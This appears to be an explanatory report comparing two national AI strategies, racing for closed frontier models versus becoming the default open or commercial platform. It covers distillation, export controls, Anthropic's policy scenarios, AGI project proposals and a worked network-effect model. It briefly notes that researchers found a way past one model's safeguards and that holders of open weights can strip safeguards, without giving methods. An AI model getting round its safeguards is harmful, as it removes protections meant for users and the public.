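# Closed frontier models or platform dominance: two national strategies for advanced AI

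## The two strategies and the choice between them

Governments that want their countries to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what leading means. Some officials and researchers want to concentrate scarce engineers and computing power on building the world's most capable AI first and keeping it in the hands of whoever built it. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Others care more about platform dominance, in which foreign firms, ministries and programmers build on a country's chips, cloud services and models by default. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, because their companies make nearly all of the models in question.

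### Training a model and running it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each calculating unit in its network affects the next. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

Developers build such a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. They first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other material. In pre-training they feed this material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training they prepare the model for use by training it further on narrower datasets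 and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. By early 2026 a leading system built from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Answering requests also takes chips, because each one runs through the network. The answer is produced in tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word, which providers sell by the million. Recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each step takes computing too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), shows how much the number of tokens can affect the cost. Kimi K3 cost about half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced some 130 million tokens on a standard suite of tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. Running the whole suite on it was therefore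 only 29% cheaper.

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, therefore limits both the models a country can make and the number of people it can serve with them. Moonshot reached the limit on serving within days of the launch. Taboga notes that demand exceeded the company's capacity and it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions.

Distillation lets developers avoid part of the cost of training by teaching a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. The student needs only the teacher's outputs, so keeping the teacher's weights secret does not prevent distillation. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because a better model must already exist.

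Distillation may also work less well on long tasks than on short ones. If the student departs from what the teacher would have done with a small, independent probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in $T$ steps is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, that is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, and a student trained only on the teacher's successes has not learned how to recover. Taboga, who makes this argument, still treats the value of distillation to a follower as an open empirical question.

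### Who controls a model after release

A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a partner controls. Customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because the training data and code stay private. There are intermediate arrangements on both sides, but the strategic argument depends mainly on whether the developer releases the weights.

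The developer of a closed model decides who may run it, and can cut off a customer or a whole country. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, but the largest ones need a lot of it. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running that model on 64 or more AI chips working together. Most users will rent such a model from a hosting company instead. When the K3 weights came out on 27 July, the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to different models. The licence still binds these providers, and requires any hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

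The same pattern applies to modifying a model. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, on the developer's terms. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model for a minority language or for medical note-taking, and can also remove its safeguards.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer watch for abuse or trace misuse to its source, and fixes reach only users who install them. It also cannot withdraw the model, because copies remain on other people's disks even if hosting sites delete theirs. A developer can therefore open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision. Closed providers also have only a narrow view of what customers do with the answers. Still, the framework is the joint work of Concordia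 AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself and had a commercial reason to play these points down.

### What to aim for and how to release

Models are one layer of the AI stack, the set of technologies that together deliver AI to a user. The bottom layer is chips, such as those of Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Data centres and cloud services rent out the chips' computing power, including Microsoft Azure in the United States and Alibaba Cloud in China. Models such as Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen run on this infrastructure. The top layer is the applications people use, such as the coding assistants Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Kimi Code, from Moonshot.

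The layers of a single product can come from different countries. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Cursor, an American coding start-up, used a Kimi model to help build its agent Composer 2. A country can therefore be the default supplier at one layer while using another country's technology at the next.

A country or company has to decide whether to aim for the strongest model or the widest use, and separately whether its models will be open or closed. Public debate often treats "closed frontier" and "open platform" as the only options, but countries and companies already use all four combinations.

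| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: the strongest model** | Anthropic with Mythos 5, available only to selected firms | Moonshot with Kimi K3, close to the frontier and free to download |
| **Aim: the widest use** | OpenAI with ChatGPT, a mass-market service on closed models | Nvidia with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a weaker model that anyone can build on |

The placings are judgements about particular products. OpenAI pursues AGI as well as subscribers, and it has published some open-weight models. Moonshot also wants more customers. But the cells do differ. In July 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5, reportedly the best model at cybersecurity tasks, to a small group of enterprises so they could find and patch weaknesses in critical software. Nvidia makes its money on chips, so it gains when more people run any model. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, a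 composite of capability tests, against 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

The usual framing leaves out the bottom-left cell. A closed product can be a platform, as Microsoft's Windows was for decades. Taboga explains that AI customers buy a service, and the model's weights are one part of it. The service also includes the software that gives the model its instructions and connects it to other tools, the capacity to run it quickly, and a contract with someone who can be held responsible. A company that has built a coding agent into its own systems, with permissions and prompts tuned to one model, would have to redo some of that work to switch, even if a free model is just as good. Companies do switch when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from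 Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Aiming for the strongest model also raises the question of where the race ends. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects the definitions that companies use. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents showed that the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI also had a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Reaching that would take a great many sales, so under this contractual definition the winner of the race would also need a successful commercial service.

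### Strategy when private firms build the models

Private companies, rather than the American and Chinese governments, design the leading models for their own reasons. A "national strategy" can mean anything from a written plan to the pattern that results when a government builds on what its companies were already doing.

China's preference for open weights seems at least partly a response to US chip controls. The controls kept the best chips from Chinese developers, and the German broadcaster DW (2026) describes them turning to dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply add compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* observes that the companies' openness also suits Xi Jinping's message about AI as an international public good, though it allows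 that this may not have been planned.

American companies have different interests in this choice. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that closed developers such as OpenAI sell access to recover the huge cost of building models, whereas cheap and widely used models raise demand for Nvidia's chips. A government that chooses between the strategies therefore also favors some of its own firms over others.

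It has six main tools for doing so. Chip controls keep advanced processors from a rival. They are a form of export controls, which are legal limits on what foreigners may buy or use. Procurement rules decide which models public bodies may use; Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. Subsidies lower the cost of building or using AI, and in China they include state-guided investment funds and vouchers for computing power. Release rules govern who may have a model. In 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos 5 and its public sibling, Fable 5, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. It also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

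A state can use export promotion and diplomacy to influence foreign buyers, for example by financing sales abroad or training future buyers. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which many analysts see as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the supply of chips, AI and critical minerals.

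A policy can serve one aim at the expense of the other. Export controls on chips slow a rival's work at the frontier, but they also cut off buyers who would otherwise have built on the exporting country's hardware.

### Why the question became urgent in July 2026

Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, made it harder for American officials to treat Chinese open models as cheaper and somewhat worse, as they could for most of 2025. Its developer, Moonshot AI, ranked it behind two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. Gordon wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model in Fable's class until early 2027. K3's output cost $15 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Fable's.

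Washington reacted quickly, in part because officials had already worked on possible measures. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 20 July 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered placing several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. Another draft plan would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues worried about innovation had blocked these plans, but K3 revived them. The law and policy site Just Security lists other ideas then under discussion, including a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models.

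The administration's public complaint was about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable, while defending open models and ordinary distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies answered with an open letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI but still not Anthropic.

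The administration did not impose the bans, and after the outcry from Silicon Valley it turned for the time being to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays New York Times reporting. The White House's AI framework, which relied on voluntary cooperation with developers, left out open models, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported on 5 August.

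## The case for concentrating on closed frontier models

American AI companies and security analysts have made the fullest case for putting scarce engineers and chips into the strongest possible models and keeping those models closed. Few of them accept every part of it, but the argument has six premises:

1. Capability follows compute. A developer that trains with more computing power gets a better model.
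2. Compute and skilled researchers are scarce, so a country that spreads them over many aims gives up capability at the top.
3. Stronger models speed up the work of building the next ones.
4. A lead therefore compounds.
5. The leader gets first use of new military and cyber capabilities, and has time to spend on safety.
6. Publishing the weights of the strongest models gives the lead away.

The premises can fail separately. If a lead does not compound, it may still be worth having, but the country has to keep spending to maintain it. If publishing weights does not let rivals catch up, a country could concentrate its resources and still release the models it builds.

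### From compute to a growing lead

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length essay by a former OpenAI employee, gave the compute premise its best-known form. It tracks the "effective compute" behind each model, which combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that hardware and methods were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of $10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$), or about tenfold a year together. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. That forecast was somewhat generous, because he put the growth in effective compute from 2019 to 2023 at about 100,000-fold, while his rounded yearly rates give 10,000-fold over four years.

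Advocates disagree about how much of AI's progress comes from chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains to using more compute, while Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with at least half. Export controls can hold a rival back for years if chips matter most, but if methods matter as much, a rival with enough chips can catch up by learning a few of them. Aschenbrenner thought China could get enough chips, since its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100. He expected electric power to be the tighter limit on the largest training clusters, and China builds power plants much faster than the United States does.

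Everyone in the debate accepts that compute is scarce. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's behalf that frontier AI requires energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. It is less clear that spreading these resources beyond training reduces capability. Chips that serve customers are not training new models, but those customers' payments fund more chips. Anthropic lists revenue among the American advantages. A country that put everything into training would soon have to find that money elsewhere.

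The third premise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. The evidence so far covers only single parts of that work. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reported that Locus, software from the start-up Intology that turns language models into researchers, scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model, and beat the human baseline when it had huge amounts of compute. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the result is Intology's. It suggests that automated research will favor whoever has the most chips, at least for this kind of task.

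In Anthropic's account, an advantage in compute compounds. A laboratory with more compute runs more experiments and finds more improvements in its methods, which let it get more out of each chip, and the cycle speeds up as models take over more of the research. But better methods also help followers once they learn them, so the lead grows only if the leader finds improvements faster than they spread. According to a report by RAND, the policy research organisation, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower that has learned the current methods can match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the compute.

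### What a lead is for

Anthropic argues that when a new model becomes able to find software vulnerabilities or coordinate drone swarms, the government that controls it can put that ability to military use within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Beijing would have been the first to use a system that finds and chains such vulnerabilities. Anthropic also worries about domestic repression, because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and policing, and capable AI may remove that limit.

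Aschenbrenner went further and argued for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. His main example in *Situational Awareness* is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq.

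So the analogy depends on that rate, and on factories building weapons almost as fast as AI designs them. Aschenbrenner granted that unknown frictions could slow this down, but thought a modest version would be enough. He also thought the leader might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack first, and he expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

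The safety argument requires a much smaller lead. Aschenbrenner argued that a country two months ahead has no margin, while one two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months to check that it can control a new system. Anthropic adds that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects a large lead to give Washington leverage in talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said during the Beijing summit in May 2026 that China was interested in discussing AI guardrails because the United States was ahead.

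The weakness in this argument is that a country's lead does not by itself give any one of its companies time to pause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still be within weeks of one another, so none of them could pause without losing ground to the other two. Aschenbrenner saw this, and it is one reason he wanted the government to take charge.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

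Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (building the most capable models), domestic adoption (using AI in companies and public bodies), global distribution (supplying the AI that the world economy runs on), and resilience (staying politically stable through the economic change). Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects model capability to cause the most consequential geopolitical changes, and because better models also help a country with adoption and distribution. But it concedes that intelligence is not enough, because China could outweigh the deficit by using slightly weaker models more widely and selling them cheaply abroad.

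Anthropic estimated that American models were then at least several months ahead. Curtis's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that Bessent had put the lead at three to six months in April. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay this close partly by using American chips, which they smuggle in or use remotely in foreign data centres. Prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their flagship models in Southeast Asia, where the export rules did not apply at the time. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers also distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the United States and its allies stopped both practices, Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

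A rough calculation gives a similar range. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. At RAND's halving rate, a follower whose compute stays flat would need $8 \log_2 11 \approx 28$ months to match a model that used 11 times as much. If its compute also grew at Aschenbrenner's rate, it would need only about a year. Both figures assume that the leader's methods reach the follower without delay and that both sides put the same share of their chips into their largest training run. The calculation does not support the claim that a lead compounds, because a constant ratio of compute produces a constant delay. For the delay to grow, the leader has to keep its methods to itself or use its own models to improve them faster.

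In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington has closed both routes by 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's best systems until 2029 or 2030. Allies and customers side with the United States, which gains a larger market and more influence over the rules for AI. In the second scenario, the routes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing spreads them quickly through its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres on older chips across poorer countries, offering cheaper models that are good enough.

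The second scenario is hard to reconcile with the ranking of the fronts, because American models are still the best in it and China gains its advantage through adoption and distribution. Anthropic would answer that China can do this only because its models are so close to the frontier. That is plausible for hacking, where the newest model may find flaws that older ones miss. It is less plausible for a ministry choosing a document assistant, because the ministry may not need the best model.

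Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten controls on chips, remote access to them and chipmaking equipment, to restrict Chinese access to American models and punish illicit distillation, and to promote exports of American AI. In asking for exports, Anthropic adopts part of the rival strategy, because it wants American infrastructure in foreign markets before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves there. It also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. Chhabra likewise warned in his testimony that America could sprint ahead on frontier models and still lose the "marathon" if its companies and agencies were slow to use them.

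### Proposals for a government project

Others have wanted much more concentration than Anthropic does. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the Defense Department. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option, because he did not trust company executives with the equivalent of nuclear weapons and did not trust start-ups to keep secrets from Chinese intelligence. By December 2026 the leading American models still came from competing companies.

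In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission voted unanimously for the report. It asked Congress to fund a program to acquire AGI, which it called "Manhattan Project-like" after the American effort that built the atomic bomb. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill government orders for them ahead of all lower-rated orders. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare". The executive summary does little to answer this criticism, because it doesn't show that China was running such a project.

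*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how a national project of this kind might work. It draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and laboratory executives, and concludes that setting up and securing such a project would be hard.

In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposed a less centralised version. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommends several "moonshots" in parallel. It argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the government could afford more than one attempt and would improve its odds by making several. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general. The memo also includes options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems, and export controls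 on source code, hardware designs and training data. On open models it recommends only that the government find a simple position, without settling whether American models should be closed.

In September 2026 Bessent in effect accepted the premises about compute and the value of a lead, but rejected the one about publishing weights. He wanted to keep advanced chips from rivals. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). A week later he told a House committee that Anthropic's Mythos was a step towards AGI. In the same testimony he called for more American open-source models to push back against China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He also warned that letting the large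 laboratories capture their regulators would stop innovation (Yeni Safak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

### Why keep the models closed

Anthropic's three requests do not include a ban on American open-weight models. The separate argument for keeping models closed rests on secrecy, revenue, monitoring and the power to withdraw access.

Secrecy protects methods as well as weights. Aschenbrenner thought that to train a frontier model, a rival needs engineers who can manage very large training runs, whom he believed China already had, and a recipe, which someone could explain in an hour-long call. He argued in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on laboratory security that these recipes would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. A company that publishes only weights does not reveal the whole recipe, but it gives rivals a finished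 model to build on and lets them collect as many of its outputs as they like without an account that someone might close.

But keeping a model closed does not make it secret. Aschenbrenner also thought American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal what it wanted. Ordinary use also exposes a model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including Claude and Gemini, since at least late 2024. Keeping models closed slows such copying and makes it more expensive.

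The revenue argument is that a closed developer is the only seller of its model and can put the profit into the next one. Any host can run an open-weight model and sell it for little more than the cost of the computing, while the developer still has to recover the cost of training. Anthropic points out that investors have questioned how Chinese open-weight companies will make money, and in May it thought those companies were starting to keep their best models private. But two months later Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, with a licence that makes large hosting firms negotiate terms. The argument may overlook ways to earn money from open weights. Closed developers also have to compete on price with other companies' open models.

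A provider that monitors use of its model can look for misuse and signs of distillation, suspend the accounts involved and warn other companies. Anthropic wants the law to make it easier to share such warnings. The provider can also refuse whole groups of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in China and other restricted regions to companies anywhere that are majority-controlled by owners based in those regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone that far. An open-weight developer can write the same rule into a licence, but it cannot cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded.

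This reasoning applies most strongly to the newest and most capable models. A country gives away little of its lead by publishing a model its rivals can already match, so it could keep its best models closed and release older or smaller ones.

### Can anyone tell when AGI has arrived?

Even people who want to race for AGI define it differently. Aschenbrenner's test was whether a model could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The commission asked for systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but also said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. The Special Competitive Studies Project treated AGI as a series of levels and expected the next one in 2025. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the law and security site Lawfare, argued that Aschenbrenner's claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.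 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction and said that events had effectively proved it wrong.

China may not be in the same AI race as the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI+, China's main plan for using AI across its economy, does not mention AGI, and that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The think tank's memo cited the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as evidence of China's ambition, but the institute's head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI and believes a true AGI must act in the physical world.

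Anthropic can largely accept this objection, because its argument requires only that models become more useful as they improve, for example at finding software flaws. It doesn't require agreement on which model counts as AGI. The objection is a bigger problem for the plans for a national project. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded. An AGI project would have no such moment, so it would be hard to say when its emergency powers should end.

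A country might reasonably neglect adoption and exports for three years to win a permanent lead. If the contest has no end, it would be neglecting them indefinitely, and the benefits of the lead would have to outweigh the losses every year. The strongest counterargument is that a lead might become permanent without anyone announcing that AGI had arrived, which depends on whether the lead compounds.

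### The advocates sell closed models

Many of the people who make this argument would profit from its success. Anthropic sells access to closed models and wants the government to act against companies that copy them and undercut its prices. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay came out. According to Transformer, it manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it, but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

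The other side has interests too. Nvidia, which calls export controls misguided, sells the chips they restrict. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic, so its criticism does not obviously serve its backers. Anthropic also acts against its short-term commercial interest when it gives up sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

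A financial motive is a reason to look for other evidence, which is easier to find for some of the premises than for others. Outsiders can measure how capability grows with compute and how far behind the Chinese models are. It is much harder for them to check how much a company's own models speed up its research, because the company holds the records. Claims about distillation were similarly hard to check before September 2026, because most of the public evidence came from the companies that said they were its victims. The statement by the three security agencies adds a government source, but it does not establish how much of China's progress came from copying.

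## The case for becoming the world's default AI platform

Supporters of platform dominance don't think a country's best model needs to be years ahead of everyone else's. Most of the arguments for this strategy come from American officials, chipmakers and investors, who disagree about whether American companies should sell their models or give them away.

### How a platform is supposed to bring power

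Each new user of an AI model makes it more attractive to others by drawing in people who build things for it. Economists call this an indirect network effect. Suppose a hospital group picks a model to summarise patient records. Its engineers write software around that model and learn how to instruct it. Other companies sell add-ons, such as a connector to a drug database, and build them first for the model with the most customers. The next hospital finds more ready-made tools for that model than for other models, so it has a reason to choose it even if a competing model does slightly better work.

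Skills and standards follow adoption of a platform. Universities teach what employers use, and procurement officers copy the technical requirements from the last contract. A newcomer then has to match the product and also fit the habits that have formed around it.

The platform's owner earns money from each layer it sells, and its engineers have the most influence when committees set formats or security rules. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* applies this to open models, arguing that most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, so they will adapt an open one to their own language and laws, and the country that made it will have lasting influence over security and standards. Something like this has begun in Japan and Singapore. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*,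 Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3 with some government funding, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Public money in two American partner countries is therefore improving Chinese models.

The owner also gets some leverage, since it can threaten to cut customers off. But using it gives every customer a reason to look for another supplier. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that American companies' use of Chinese models surged when the US government's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, although that use had already been high since February. A country whose companies publish their models' weights has less leverage of this kind, but it can still decide what to publish next and which chips the next model will run on best.

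### How a cheaper, weaker product can win

The numbers in this example are invented. Two services, Strong and Cheap, compete for the same customers. Strong does better work, which customers value at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $100 a month. Strong starts with all the customers and all the add-on tools. A full set of tools is worth $40 a month, and each service has tools in proportion to its share of customers. Once a year, customers pick the better deal based on the previous year's shares.

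Let $p$ be the monthly saving from choosing Cheap and $b_t$ its share of customers in year $t$. Strong's advantage in tools is then worth $40(1-b_t)-40b_t = 40(1-2b_t)$ dollars a month. A customer chooses Cheap if the saving is larger than the value of Strong's better work plus its advantage in tools, so Cheap's share a year later is

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{p - 40(1-2b_t)}{100}$$

Suppose Cheap costs $54 less. In the first year, anyone who switches gives up $40 worth of tools, so only the 14% of customers who value the better work at less than $14 switch. Some toolmakers follow them, which reduces the loss from switching to $28.80, and in the second year Cheap has 25% of customers.

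| | Cheap costs $46 less | Cheap costs $54 less |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6% | 14% |
| Year 2 | 11% | 25% |
| Year 4 | 18% | 41% |
| Year 6 | 22% | 52% |
| In the long run | 30% | 70% |

With the larger saving, Cheap passes half the market in the sixth year without having improved. By the end it has the better tools, and only the 30% of customers with the most demanding work stay with Strong. With the smaller saving, Cheap never gets past 30%. An $8 difference in price moves Cheap's final share by 40 percentage points. If the tools worked equally well with both services, it would move the share by only 8 points, from 46% to 54%.

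This explains why supporters of the platform strategy care so much about price and acting early. A government that subsidised Cheap by $8 a month could change which product became the default, and so could a price cut by Strong's owner.

Customers have behaved partly as the example predicts. AI Central reports that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on tests of agent tasks at about a fifth of the cost, and that its customers on Vercel, a cloud platform for developers, increased 80-fold in its first week there. Vercel's Harpreet Arora said companies now send each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough. This is good evidence that price matters, but it also counts against the feedback, because a company that can redirect its requests from one day to the next isn't kept on one model by its tools.

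### Exporting the whole stack

In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States would have won if American companies had, say, 80% of the world market in five years. He added that America would have done something very wrong if Huawei had 80%, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. This goal doesn't require open weights. A foreign bank that pays for ChatGPT through Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips, adds to the American share of the markets for models, cloud services and chips.

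Sacks had a reason to prefer market share to a lead. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he saw five American companies competing hard at the frontier, which made it seem unlikely that one model would dominate everything. If the leading models stay close in capability, distribution matters more. He acknowledged that this could change, and he still cared about the lead. In June 2026, after leaving the White House post, he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that every month counted, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

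His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that "the metric is market share" across chips, models and applications, and suggested counting the tokens that models produce. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) notes that this would be hard, especially for Chinese systems. Token counts also give a cheap answer the same weight as an expensive one, so a country's models could produce most of the world's tokens while earning little of the revenue.

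The advisory firm American Global Strategies, which draws on former senior American officials, turned this view into a wider programme. Its *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that the United States has to win on quantity and price as well as performance, so that foreign governments and companies prefer American chips, cloud services, models and applications to Chinese ones. The firm wants lighter regulation, faster permits for power plants and data centres, and more visas for skilled engineers. It fears that within a few years China could offer developing countries a complete stack of its own and bind them to Chinese technical standards.

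The firm would therefore keep export controls only for a few chokepoints, because broad controls lead foreign companies to find other suppliers. It thinks controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful. It also predicts that whoever ends up with the largest AI ecosystem will have a significant presence in the Chinese market.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a strong objection to this when he called chip sales to China self-defeating for anyone who wants American market share. If a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips and a bank in Nairobi builds on that model, the United States has gained a chip customer but lost a model customer. Krishnan replied that chip sales to China also take revenue from Huawei, which slows its progress. Both effects are real, and market share across the whole stack doesn't settle which matters more, because it doesn't show how to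 weigh a lost model customer against a sold chip. Beijing also complicated Krishnan's argument in September 2025 by telling its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

### Giving the models away

The other version of the platform strategy gives good models away and earns money from what people need to use them. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls this commoditising a complement. When models become cheap and interchangeable, people use them more and spend more on the chips, cloud computing and applications that go with them.

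Publishing weights also appeals to developers short of chips. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, and Scientific American notes that releasing the weights would let other organisations host it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that the original company gets an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself. She said this is especially useful to a company trying to displace an incumbent. At the model layer, however, most incumbents are American.

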